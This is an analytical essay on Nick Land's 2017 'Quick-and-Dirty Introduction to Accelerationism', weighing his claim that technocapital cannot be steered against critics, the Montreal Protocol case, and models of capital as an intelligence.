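# Nick Land's "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism" and the claim that technocapital cannot be steered

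## What is the essay, and where did its ideas come from?

*A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* is an essay of about 1,500 words by the British philosopher Nick Land, published in the online magazine Jacobite on 25 May 2017. Land argues that commerce and technology drive each other in a loop that speeds itself up and serves no purpose beyond its own growth. He says the loop now moves faster than people and their institutions can deliberate, so any decision about it will probably come too late.

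Accelerationism, in Land's sense, is the view that capitalism is a self-reinforcing process. Despite its title, the essay is difficult for newcomers. Land relies on cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things), a French book from 1972 and his own writing from the 1990s, and he explains very little of it. He also leaves out some of the terms readers most associate with him. "Technocapital", his word for commerce and technology taken as one process, comes from a 1994 talk and doesn't appear in the essay. The related claim that capital is itself an intelligence comes from other texts, mainly "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Teleoplexy" (2014).

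### Land's career

Land, born in 1962, wrote a doctorate at the University of Essex on Martin Heidegger's reading of the poet Georg Trakl and then became a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Warwick. His early politics were revolutionary left. According to Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026), Land still hoped for an insurrection against capitalism around 1988, but by 1993 he had begun to think that capitalism's own inventions would do more damage to human self-importance than any insurrection could. Lê, who has written a book on Land, sees the attack on human self-importance as constant through all of Land's changes of side.

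In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, a Warwick colleague known for her "cyberfeminism", founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a loose collective of graduate students, artists and philosophers. Spike Art Magazine places the critic Mark Fisher, the writer Kodwo Eshun and Steve Goodman, who records as Kode9, in its circle. Members read cyberpunk novels alongside French philosophy, listened to jungle and took a good deal of amphetamine. According to the New Yorker's profile of Land, *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), they believed that the self-regulating and self-feeding processes of computing also underlie genetics, markets and thermodynamics. If so, one can analyse an economy as a circuit, as Land does in his 2017 essay.

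The unit lost its funding, and Land left academia in 1998. In the early 2000s he was working in Shanghai as a journalist and travel guide editor. By then he had moved far to the right. His long 2012 online essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", gave a name and a philosophical basis to neoreaction, a movement of bloggers hostile to democracy. The essay is about the work of Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who wants states to operate as businesses. Land argues that democracy steadily moves resources from productive people to unproductive ones and will ruin itself by doing so.

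Land does not argue for authoritarian government in the 2017 essay, and his claim about feedback does not depend on such an argument. Authoritarianism and the feedback claim are related, because he sees democratic politics as a brake on the process and wants that brake to fail. But a reader could accept his account of the feedback loop and draw the opposite political conclusion.

### Feedback and deterritorialization

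A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. This is negative feedback, a loop that corrects departures from a set state. Land's other example is the governor of a steam engine, which closes the steam valve as the engine speeds up and opens it as the engine slows.

In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change. For example, when a microphone is held in front of the loudspeaker it feeds, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it back, and the microphone picks it up again. If each trip around this loop strengthens the hum by ten per cent, it is about 2.6 times as strong after ten trips and 117 times as strong after fifty, and the room fills with a howl, but if each trip weakens it by ten per cent, it dies away. The hum keeps growing only if each trip makes it stronger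 than it was before. Land assumes that capitalism meets this condition and does not try to measure whether it does.

Land's loop has two parts, commercialization and industrialization, which he writes "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". He does not spell out the steps, but presumably a wider market makes it profitable to build better machines, the machines produce cheaper goods, and the cheaper goods widen the market again.

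Land had long preferred positive feedback, which amplifies change, to negative feedback, which keeps a system stable. In a text from the 1990s, Plant and Land accused Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, of making propaganda against positive feedback and so creating a science of stability that shut out the future.

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari coined the word "deterritorialization" for a process breaking away from fixed forms. For example, when a farm labourer bound by custom to one village and one master leaves for the city to work for whoever pays, their labour is no longer tied to that place and rank. Land treats deterritorialization as another name for positive feedback, and its opposite, territorialization, as the product of negative feedback. This lets him discuss engineering and social history as one subject, and claim that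 deterritorialization "is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about".

### The passage from *Anti-Oedipus*

Deleuze and Guattari published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, when the energy of the French uprising of May 1968 was fading. Many on the left responded by calling for Leninist or Maoist discipline. In *The Persistence of the Negative*, the British critic Benjamin Noys (2010) places the book in a rival current of writers who distrusted all discipline and looked for the forces of revolt inside capitalism. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital, and these writers proposed to break through that barrier by turning capitalism against itself.

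The passage that Land quotes starts by asking which path is the revolutionary one. Samir Amin, an Egyptian-French economist, had advised Third World countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari call this a curious revival of the fascist "economic solution", and ask about the opposite course: "To go still further, that is, in the movement of the market". Perhaps, they suggest, the flows that capitalism releases are not yet deterritorialized enough. They close with a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process", and the remark that we haven't seen anything yet. (The phrase goes back to a fragment about the levelling of European man, which Nietzsche thought one should hasten.)

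Land's claim that accelerationism was already present in this passage "in its entirety" is hard to accept. Deleuze and Guattari put the idea as a series of questions and a "perhaps", in a book that offers other pathways too, as Noys (2014) points out in *Malign Velocities*. They also wanted the process to end in something other than capitalism. So did Marx, whose 1848 speech on free trade Land cites as a forerunner. Marx voted for free trade because he expected it to push the conflict between workers and owners to the breaking point and bring on a social revolution. Land keeps the idea of acceleration but drops the aim of replacing capitalism. In his version, capitalism constantly destroys and remakes itself, so intensifying it and destroying it are the same thing.

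A second difference bears directly on the feedback argument. For Deleuze and Guattari, capitalism breaks old bonds and then ties people down again, above all in the family. Mark Fisher (2008), in *Nihilism without negativity*, thought their analysis was important because it treats capital as the tension between dissolving everything and holding it back. He suggested that a capital without restraints might be only a fantasy, perhaps capital's own. In Land's terms, the negative feedback that restrains capitalism would then be part of capitalism itself. In the 2017 essay, Land instead treats it as an external drag, one of the "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions" of a process that is otherwise pure runaway, but he gives no argument for placing it outside.

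### "Meltdown"

Land had quoted the same passage 23 years earlier in "Meltdown", a talk he gave at the Virtual Futures conference at Warwick in spring 1994. The talk opens with "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Epoch Magazine explains this as the point at which markets, intelligence and machinery become so tightly joined that capitalism seems to run as an autonomous circuit. Land dates the start of the process to the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation combined with the spread of trade. He says the interaction of technology and the economy then reinforces itself and breaks up the social order, while politics "tries to get a grip".

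In the talk, Land gives a timetable of the thresholds through which the process passes, dated 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before it, from 256 years down to one, so the series approaches 2012 without ever passing it. The timetable illustrates neatly what a runaway would look like, but it is plainly a construction, since Land attaches no measurement to any of the dates, and 2012 came and went. In the 2017 essay, he speaks of a horizon that is closing in but names no year.

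"Meltdown" also gave the name "Human Security System" to whatever holds the runaway back, as a thermostat does in a feedback system. Land introduces the Human Security System as the core of a police-like politics devoted to an ideal of self-sufficiency. Later in the talk he describes it as the worldwide concentration of the command-and-control programs that sustain government at every scale. He compares these programs to ROM, computer memory that ordinary use cannot rewrite. The system includes states, as well as schools and universities, which in his view exist to prevent learning.

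Much of this survives in the later essay in plainer words. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" becomes the statement that mankind is the "temporary host" of the process and not its master. Land's attitude to resistance changes more. In 1994 he was in a way recruiting, listing tactics for sabotaging the Human Security System and declaring every political institution a target. The 2017 essay leaves out sabotage because he now thinks the institutions are breaking down on their own.

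### The word "accelerationism"

Land did not call his philosophy accelerationism in the 1990s; the closest term in "Meltdown" is the tag "meltdown acceleration". Published accounts disagree about the name's origin and what it first referred to. Lê credits Noys's 2010 book and says that Noys did not mention Land there. The New Yorker says Noys coined the word in 2008 to describe Land's vision of capitalism.

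Blog posts from the time document most of this history. On 19 October 2008, during the financial crash, Alex Williams, who would later co-write the best-known accelerationist manifesto, posted *Xenoeconomics and Capital Unbound* (2008) under the name Alex. He described capital as an alien form of life and proposed using it to dissolve states, corporations and the human self-image. Noys replied the next day in *Accelerationism* (2008), saying he had coined the term, "unless someone out there proposed it w/o my knowledge". The novelist Roger Zelazny had used it in *Lord of Light* (1967), which Noys later recalled having read. Noys traced the strategy from Marx through the playwright Bertolt Brecht to the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, whose *Libidinal Economy* (1974) he called "the book of accelerationism". He did not mention Land, but Fisher, a former member of the CCRU, made the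 connection in a post the same day, calling Williams's position "something like a left Landianism".

The New Yorker is therefore right about the year but wrong about the target. Lê dates the coinage two years too late but is right about the passage that defines the word in the 2010 book. In that passage, Noys discusses Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard, and sums up their shared position as "the worse the better". Noys already knew Land's work, however. In *Malign Velocities* he recalls reading Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s, when he called their position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". He says that a revival of these ideas in the 2000s, including the republication of Land's essays, prompted the new term. He may be conflating events, because the main collection, *Fanged Noumena*, came out only in 2011.

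*Nowhere Fast* (2023), an essay on the blog Xenogothic, presents the first accelerationism much more as an attempt to deal with the 2008 financial crisis, and the failure of anything new to come out of it, than as a continuation of 1990s theory. This account fits Williams's post, which begins with the bank bailouts, but fits badly with Land's own history, in which one idea returns in waves from 1972 onwards.

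Within five years, a movement had adopted the critic's label as its own. In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which founded left-accelerationism, a programme to free technological progress from capitalism. Writing in e-flux the same year, Williams called Land the "key figure" in the whole discussion. In 2014 Maya B. Kronic and Armen Avanessian published *#Accelerate*, an anthology of more than 500 pages that presented writers as far back as Marx and the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler as the movement's forerunners. It included Land but not Noys, as the Radical Philosophy review *A Marxist heresy?* observed. Land's theory of capitalism is entirely different from the white-supremacist "accelerationism" that Lê describes, whose followers commit terrorist violence to hasten social collapse and a race war, as in the Christchurch murders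 of 2019.

In his 2017 introduction, Land explains a word that others had since applied to him, and he credits it to Noys, an opponent who had invented it for a line of French thinkers. Noys used it to name a strategy of driving capitalism to extremes in order to be rid of it, which somebody would have to carry out. Land defines accelerationism as "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", which does not depend on anyone in particular. He does not hold to this consistently. A few paragraphs earlier he seems to recommend a course of action when he writes that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it".

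## Why does Land think the process cannot be steered?

Land's 2017 essay contains a short argument under a good deal of imagery, and he doesn't set it out in order. Nor does he use the word "steer". He writes of a "brake failure" and of events that seem ever more out of control. Put in order, Land's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Commercialization and industrialization excite each other, so growth in either one brings more growth in the other.
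2. As this loop closes, it depends less and less on anything outside it. It serves no end except its own growth, and mankind merely hosts it.
3. Change therefore speeds up, while thinking and deciding still take time. The time left for any decision shrinks.
4. Institutions see the problem only when it has already overtaken them, so alarm and calls to act come late.

Land thinks people miss the third step because they assume they will have time to think, as they did in the past. He imagines that when humanity finally announces that it has to do something, the reply will be "You're finally saying that now?" He also suggests that the shrinking of decision time and the expansion of the modern world drive each other, and compares them to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion crushes the fuel for a second. Presumably he means that institutions without enough time to decide anything can't slow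 the process, which then leaves them even less time.

Land rules out capitalism wrecking itself, because he thinks it grows through destruction, an idea he traces to Marx's 1848 speech on free trade. This is plausible for some kinds of destruction. If a cheaper rival bankrupts a cotton mill, the mill's customers go to the rival and more cloth gets made. It is much less plausible for a banking collapse that freezes lending or a war that flattens factories, since either can shrink commerce and industry together for years.

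### The loop in numbers

Land gives no equations, so this example only illustrates how his argument works. Suppose commerce and industry both start at 100, and at every step each grows by 10 per cent of the other's size. Both reach 110 after one step, 121 after two and about 259 after ten.

If a brake removes 10 per cent of both commerce and industry at each step, gains and losses cancel and both stay at 100. With a weaker brake of 8 per cent, they still grow, but take 35 steps to double instead of about seven. If the 10 per cent brake acts on industry alone, growth settles at about 6 per cent a step, because commerce has no brake and keeps adding to industry. Whether there is a runaway therefore depends on how strong the brakes are and where they act.

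Suppose next that a parliament needs ten steps to reach a decision. If the process grows by 10 per cent per step, it is 2.6 times larger when the law arrives than when the debate began. At 20 per cent, it is 6.2 times larger. This growth during deliberation is the core of Land's case, but he also assumes, without measuring either, that the growth rate rises and that deliberation doesn't keep up. If growth stayed at 10 per cent, the process would always be 2.6 times larger after a ten-step decision, so the gap would not widen in proportion. If the parliament learned to decide in five steps, the process would be only 2.5 times larger by the end, even at 20 per cent growth.

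Finally, suppose there is a ceiling at 1,000, and growth slows in proportion as the two quantities approach it. After ten steps they have reached about 226, compared with 259 without a ceiling. After fifty steps they are at about 940, whereas without a ceiling they would have passed 11,000. Early on, a loop with a limit looks much like one without, so a distant ceiling would do little to help the parliament. Fillip's *Decapitalism Left Scarcity and the State* raises such a limit as an objection to stories of relentless acceleration, which at times treat technology as if it moved itself, although it consumes energy, usually from finite sources.

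### What "cannot be steered" could mean

Land runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One reason is that nobody stands outside the process to control it. Governments need tax revenue, firms need profits and voters need wages, so they all depend on the process they would have to control. The essay supports this mostly with the image of mankind as the process's host. Lê gives a better argument in the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, describing how competition compels producers to reinvest most of their profits in improving production. An owner who spends the profits on yachts will lose customers to one who buys better machines. So even the people who seem to be in charge can't slow down alone, but this argument doesn't rule out their slowing down together under a rule that binds all of them.

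Control also doesn't require an outside controller. A steam engine's governor controls the engine even though it is part of the engine and driven by it.

Land also claims that collective decisions come too late. Whether they do is an empirical question about how fast things change and how fast people decide, and the answer could differ from one technology to the next. Writers who share none of Land's enthusiasm also lend the claim support. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa thinks that acceleration has made it "problematic" to expect societies to shape their development democratically, though this is a much weaker claim than saying they can't.

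Land's remaining claim, that anything able to feed acceleration consistently will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", is true by definition. He concludes from it that one can confidently dismiss left-accelerationism. But if a planned economy invented things faster than any market does, and an elected board chose which inventions to pursue, that economy would be capital by Land's definition, and the board would be steering it. The definition means that left-accelerationists would have to call their system capitalism, but it doesn't settle who directs the system or whether they can decide in time.

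### The left-accelerationist alternative

Srnicek and Williams wrote *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) partly against Land. They accept that competition drives technology forward, but they think he confuses speed with acceleration. They say capitalism moves fast in a fixed direction, towards profit, and they want an acceleration that is "also navigational", meaning one that can explore other directions.

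They complain that capitalism now holds technology back, through patent wars and endless small variations on the same products. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but work has instead spread into the rest of life. They want to keep the existing infrastructure of production, finance and logistics and use it for common ends. Their model is Cybersyn, a project of Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the early 1970s, which linked factories by telex to a single mainframe computer so that planners could follow the economy and simulate it. They admit that Cybersyn failed and blame the political and technical limits of the time.

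Srnicek and Williams think planners can steer by estimating a range of likely outcomes, acting, and correcting the design along the way, with a central plan working alongside improvised networks. They don't imagine that planners could foresee everything, so their idea is more modest than their talk of "maximal mastery" suggests.

In his 2017 essay, Land replies that they can only draw their line by separating capitalism from technological acceleration, a distinction he calls "wholly artificial". He likens the programme to Leninism without the NEP, the partial return to markets that Lenin allowed in 1921, and says the movement has since dissolved back into ordinary socialism. *A Marxist heresy?* partly agrees with this last point. The manifesto's key word, "repurposing", belongs to an older Marxist tradition of taking over the means of production, and the review warns against confusing "speeding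 up" with "steering". The warning applies to Land too, because nearly everything he says is about whether the process can be slowed. Even if nobody can slow it, somebody might still be able to steer it, provided they see the obstacle early enough.

Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, made a factual argument that the distinction isn't artificial. He wrote that Land's engine of innovation "has run dry". Decades of deregulation had produced only slightly better gadgets, while the great Soviet and American space programmes, which were state projects, shrank from the 1970s under political pressure and budget cuts. If invention slows as markets get freer, then commerce and industry are not exciting each other in the way Land's argument requires. This objection was reasonable in 2013, but recent progress in AI has made it very hard to maintain. Williams also objected that profit decides which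 inventions get made, which doesn't depend on invention being slow.

Noys rejects both camps. In *Malign Velocities*, he argues that stories about machines speeding themselves up tend to hide the people involved. Detroit car workers in the 1970s heard a great deal about automation, but radical Black workers among them answered that much of it was old-fashioned speed-up, with managers running the line faster in unsafe conditions. Noys finds a similar hint in William Gibson's 1984 cyberpunk novel *Neuromancer*, which compares a lawless city to an experiment by a bored researcher with one thumb on the fast-forward button. The comparison suggests that someone chose to let the city accelerate unchecked. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) argues more generally that accelerationists turn technology into "a mythic force" and lose sight of the question of who controls it.

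If Noys is right, some people already steer the process, but the public isn't among them. Land's essay contains an answer of sorts: "The process is not to be critiqued. The process is the critique." On this view, capitalism tests and discards its own arrangements, including managers, more ruthlessly than any critic could. The manager in Detroit speeds up the line because otherwise a competitor will. But this repeats the argument from competition and has the same weakness, because a law on line speeds would also bind the competitor.

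### The Cathedral as a brake

Land's other writings raise more serious problems for his claim than his critics do. The essay mentions "inhibitions" of the process only in passing, but *Re-Accelerationism*, a post on his blog Xenosystems, gives them as much weight as the acceleration itself. There he calls neoreaction "Accelerationism with a flat tire", because neoreactionaries recognise that something has been holding acceleration back. Alongside industrial capitalism he sees an "ever more perfectly weighted decelerator" that grows by draining capitalism's momentum. He calls it the Cathedral, a term Yarvin popularised for progressive institutions seen as a kind of church, with an orthodoxy and heresies but no leader.

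Land describes this brake in terms from control engineering. A crude thermostat overshoots, corrects itself, and overshoots the other way, which engineers call hunting. He thinks politics under the Cathedral also swings violently but still suppresses the runaway. In this post, uncompensated runaway is the "guiding objective" of his wing of neoreaction, something he hopes for that isn't happening yet.

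This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that institutions are too slow to affect the process. Land could say that nobody steers the Cathedral either, since he thinks it organised itself. But people debated and passed the tax laws and regulations that slow the process. Land also protects the idea of the Cathedral from evidence by defining it through its effect. He writes that one can work out what it would take to prevent the singularity, "and the Cathedral is what it will be". If capital is defined as whatever accelerates history and the Cathedral as whatever slows it, any course of events would fit his account.

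Land makes similar concessions in conversation. In *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation* (Bauer and Tomažin, 2017), an interview published a month after the essay, he says that social chaos is "a bad flag for acceleration" because the party of order always ends up suppressing the party of chaos, as it did in the French Revolution and in Nixon's America. When the interviewers remark that all this talk of having a programme makes him sound like a left-accelerationist, he admits the problem. In the conversation with Lê, he says that ordinary property exists only by permission of a higher political authority, and that no theory of capitalism is adequate until it explains how capital defends itself politically. This seems right to me as a description of property, but an authority that can grant permission can also attach conditions to it.

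The most charitable way to reconcile these texts is to suppose that institutions could once restrain technocapital but are now losing that ability. The phrase "brake failure" suggests this, as does the essay's reference to a "profound institutional crisis". But this is a claim about when institutions lost control, so Land would need to show that they were weaker in 2017 than in, say, 1950 or 1990, and he gives no evidence of that.

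### Unconditional accelerationism

Land ends by naming the unconditional accelerationists as his successors, and they explain why attempts to slow the process eventually fail. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), published two months before Land's essay, argues that collective control may work for a while, but that feedback makes societies more complex and, in the long run, too complex to control.

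The argument starts from Marx's formula for capital, in which money buys commodities that sell for more money, and the larger sum starts the next round. As this process spreads, trade networks, technologies and customs become entangled. Anyone who wants to manage them has to observe and classify the parts, but the number of possible arrangements soon becomes too large to handle. The illustration comes from Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist who built "homeostats", devices that keep changing their settings until they find a stable state together. Four connected homeostats with 25 inner states each have about 390,000 possible combinations of states and could settle in a couple of seconds. With a hundred, the number of combinations has 140 digits, and the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

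A government could therefore regain control only by reducing variety. Synthetic Zero infers that it would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, obstruct new technology and stop people from making and using tools. On this account, a government can slow the process, but doing so gets harder as complexity rises and eventually becomes impossible.

This is a better argument than any in Land's essay, but it proves less than it seems to, because the astronomical search time applies when every homeostat is connected to every other. If the hundred homeostats are split into 25 separate groups of four, each group settles in seconds. Real economies lie somewhere between these cases. A regulator also rarely needs to stabilise everything at once, and may only want less of one chemical in the air. A reader commenting under the essay adds that even if every structure eventually dissolves,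 people still have to decide how to live in the meantime, and temporary stability may be all they need.

Unconditional accelerationists call their position "anti-praxis". Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) complains that people constantly confuse this with "do nothing". Synthetic Zero rejects steering by a mass political subject but holds that smaller firms and individuals can still navigate the process, and the essay recommends leaving existing institutions and trading outside the state. One reader, following the philosopher Ray Brassier, objects that if the public gives up on strategy, some smaller group with a strategy will steer instead.

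### The case of the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were a success of the kind Land describes. They were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and for decades wider markets and greater production increased each other. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required deep cuts. Later amendments required a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

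Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the ozone hole had opened by then. But the treaty still came in time to work, so the claim that collective decisions always come too late is false.

Governments changed what was profitable by restricting CFCs, and companies responded. A defender of Land would reply that companies switched because they had profitable substitutes. Chemical companies such as DuPont, which had resisted controls, accepted them once they could expect to sell replacements, so on this view commerce merely exchanged one product for another. Without substitutes, the treaty would indeed have been far harder to agree. But the replacements generally cost more than CFCs, and few customers had a reason to buy them until governments restricted CFCs. The treaty also limited trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer couldn't simply move abroad and undersell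 everyone else.

That is steering in the ordinary sense, although it didn't slow the wider loop. People kept buying refrigerators and air conditioners in growing numbers. Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well. CFCs were also unusually easy to regulate because they had few producers, a limited range of uses and replacements within reach. Fossil fuels have more producers and uses and are harder to replace, and a technology that spread in months would not leave thirteen years to negotiate a treaty.

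## In what sense would capital be an intelligence?

Land never quite calls capital an intelligence in his 2017 essay. He writes that the loop between commerce and industry shows "ever greater autonomy, or automation" as it closes, treating the two words as equivalent. But a washing machine is automated, since it runs through its cycle without help, and it still isn't autonomous because it has no ends of its own. Land does write that the process's "only purpose is itself", though this could be read as a colourful way of saying that growth causes more growth. He mentions artificial intelligence only near the end, in a list of new technologies.

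He also defines accelerationism as the self-awareness of capitalism. But accelerationists are people, and if a few philosophers living under capitalism understand it, that makes capitalism self-aware only in the sense that a city is aware of its traffic when its residents are.

### "Machinic Desire"

Land had made a much stronger claim in "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena*. It starts with the opening scene of *Blade Runner*, a film about manufactured humans, or replicants, who hide among ordinary people. Land describes capital as similarly disguised. He writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources.

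Much of the essay is about Freud, who described the nervous system as a device for getting rid of stimulation, which is a form of negative feedback. Land is more interested in the compulsions that Freud found hard to explain this way, such as patients' repeated return to a trauma, and he explains them by positive feedback. He thinks the pursuit of money also works by positive feedback. He considers "greed" an obsolete psychological category, because a tycoon trying to double ten billion dollars has no personal need for the extra money. Land compares such a person to a servo-mechanism, a component that helps capital expand.

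Land's best illustration comes from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. Organic molecules began as part of the crystals' machinery, gradually took over the copying, and eventually did without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines are now starting to do the same to biological life. In Land's version, people are the clay. Cairns-Smith's proposal remains speculative, but it shows how something could become independent without a plan, using only the resources of whatever it replaces. It doesn't support the idea of an invasion from the future, since nobody supposes that DNA was directing the clay before DNA existed.

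Land locates the intelligence in markets. He calls them part of the infrastructure of production, "its immanent intelligence", meaning that the intelligence works inside production and doesn't come from managers above. He therefore thinks that abolishing markets to rescue an economy from capital is like removing someone's cortex to cure their false beliefs.

### Can the future act on the present?

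*Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian article on Land's theory of time, attributes to him the claims that the future is as real as the past and that it can interfere with the present. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona calls this understanding of time "near-mystical". Land offers no evidence that effects can precede their causes in an economy, but he doesn't need any, because two ordinary processes would make it look much as if they did.

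In "Teleoplexy", his contribution to the 2014 anthology *#Accelerate*, Land points out that prices include expectations about the future, so values that don't yet exist influence what people do now. For example, at an interest rate of 7 per cent, a reliable promise of £100 million in ten years is worth about £51 million today, and a company can spend that money on steel and wages long before any earnings arrive. But the company can do this because of a forecast made in the present, and forecasts can be wrong. During the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors put money into schemes for new lines, but companies never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised, so the future railways can't have caused the investment in those lines.

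Convergence could also make it easy, looking back, to imagine that machine intelligence had been pulling history toward it. If competition rewards automation wherever it starts, many different histories might lead to machine intelligence without being pulled there, just as water from many springs reaches the sea without the sea attracting it.

Without backward causation, Land's "invasion" becomes a forecast that competition will produce machine intelligence whatever people want. This claim is still interesting, but it means no invader was at work in the Renaissance or the industrial revolution, and the forecast might have turned out false.

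### Prices as self-measurement

"Teleoplexy" is much closer to an economic theory. Land begins with what the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk called "roundaboutness". A fisher who stops fishing for a day to weave a net eats less now to catch more later. This act is both saving and toolmaking, which is why Land thinks economics and technology are barely separable.

A fisher weaves a net to catch fish to eat. Land thinks that as toolmaking continues, tools increasingly serve to make better tools, until the means of production become its purpose. He calls a process that intensifies itself in this way, and so comes to look purposeful, "teleoplexy", and writes that it is "indistinguishable from intelligence".

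Prices let the process evaluate itself. A company's share price is roughly an estimate of what its staff, machines and ideas will earn. If the estimate rises, the company can raise money more cheaply and expand, and its later results then correct the estimate. Across a whole economy, the system continually assesses its parts and moves resources between them. Land imagines a further stage in which markets find the prices that would speed up technological development the most, and direct money into automation and self-improving machines accordingly.

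Land acknowledges that teleoplexy is hard to measure through prices. Prices only compare goods with one another, so they provide no absolute measure. They also depend on guesses about the future, and those guesses change what they estimate. Governments manipulate money as well. Land says accelerationism must eventually measure teleoplexy "or disintegrate trying", but he proposes no unit of measurement.

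Land is also more cautious about the outcome here than in his other writings. He asks what it would take for the process to become aware of itself, which implies that it isn't yet. He allows that some powerful institution might abort the process in the name of "friendly AI", and that left-accelerationists might use a state to disrupt it. Three years later he confidently dismissed left-accelerationism without explaining what had ruled out such disruption.

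### Processing information, seeming to have a goal, being an agent

Calling capital an intelligence could mean that markets process information, that they behave as if pursuing a goal, or that capital is an agent with its own ends. Land switches between these meanings without saying so.

There is good evidence that markets process information. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the standard example in 1945. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. One test of the idea is whether a market reaches results that no individual trader had enough information to work out. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated auctions in which computer programs made random bids, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. This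 fits Land's view that the intelligence is in the market rather than the traders, but it also makes that intelligence seem less impressive, since a simple auction rule was enough to produce it.

To show that a system behaves as if it had a goal, one has to see it reach the same result by a different route when something blocks its way. The psychologist William James observed that iron filings press forever against a card placed between them and a magnet, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Money also got around an obstacle in the 1970s, when American regulators capped the interest that banks could pay and savers moved into money market funds, which were outside the cap. But the savers' wish for a better return explains this completely. For capital as a whole to have even an apparent goal, it would have to keep growing despite obstacles in ways that the participants'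 own aims don't explain.

Land's comparison with biology helps a little. Eyes look designed for seeing because animals with better eyes left more offspring, and competition could make firms look designed for growth in the same way. But natural selection requires rivals, which firms and countries have and the world economy doesn't, so the comparison can't show that the world economy as a whole has evolved to pursue anything.

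The claim that capital is an agent needs much more evidence. This would include decisions that make sense as steps towards capital's own growth but not as anybody's attempt to earn money, win votes or keep a job. Treating capital as an agent should also predict events better than the usual method of studying firms, households and governments separately. Land gives no such cases. In "Teleoplexy" he suggests that traditional ideas of ownership and legal personhood would hide these agents. They might, but then we couldn't tell whether an agent was hidden or didn't exist.

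### A mathematical model of capital

Carissimo and Korecki (2024) tried to make the idea precise in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. They use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In their model, capital comes in countable units, like cents. Each unit lets whoever controls it observe something and do something. For example, a shop's owner can see what customers buy and can restock. Some actions create new units, which make new observations and actions possible. An agent is whatever controls a group of units, so it could be a person, a company, a country or a computer program.

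Each agent tries to maximise the total units it will gain, counting later units for less. Suppose an agent can have either ten units now or three units at every step forever, starting now. If each step of delay reduces a unit's value by 10 per cent, the stream is worth 30, so the agent chooses it. If each step halves the value, the stream is worth only six, so the agent takes the ten.

Carissimo and Korecki conclude that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that numerical optimisation determines what happens to it. A recommendation algorithm that turns users' data into advertising revenue would count. An investor's moral decision to avoid arms manufacturers would not, because Carissimo and Korecki assume that such values can't be reduced to quantities. They also deny that optimisation involves any intent. People can find meaning in prices, as they do in the output of a language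 model, even though capital meant nothing by them.

The model shows that one can describe an economy in the same terms as an AI system, but Carissimo and Korecki assume, rather than show, that capital seeks to grow. They also give this goal to each agent separately. Two firms in a price war are both trying to grow, but together they may destroy more capital than they create. The model doesn't combine these competing aims into one goal for capital as a whole. Carissimo and Korecki leave testing it against events such as economic crises to later work.

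Carissimo and Korecki also argue informally that capital has something like a collective will, because it continues to grow by damaging nature and selling weapons even though most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars. But an outcome that nobody wants isn't evidence of a will. A traffic jam is also an outcome that nobody wants, and it has no will. They themselves note that investments in nature can be profitable too, and that trade does better in peacetime.

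The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi agree that markets process more information than any person could, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. They regard markets as social technologies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A price does this for supply and demand, and a government's official categories do it for a population. In a 2023 essay in The Economist, they included large language models among these technologies. They think such technologies can do harm, and compare them to shoggoths, the servant creatures in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebel against their makers. Land had used the same image in "Teleoplexy", where he calls the rule of capital a "shoggothic insurgency".

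Farrell and Shalizi's account is the better one on present evidence. It explains why markets are so vast, impersonal and indifferent to the people they harm, and it doesn't require capital to want anything. Land might reply that it makes markets sound too easy to redesign. But competition between firms and between states explains much of why markets are hard to redesign, also without treating capital as an agent.

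### Why Land expects human goals to disappear

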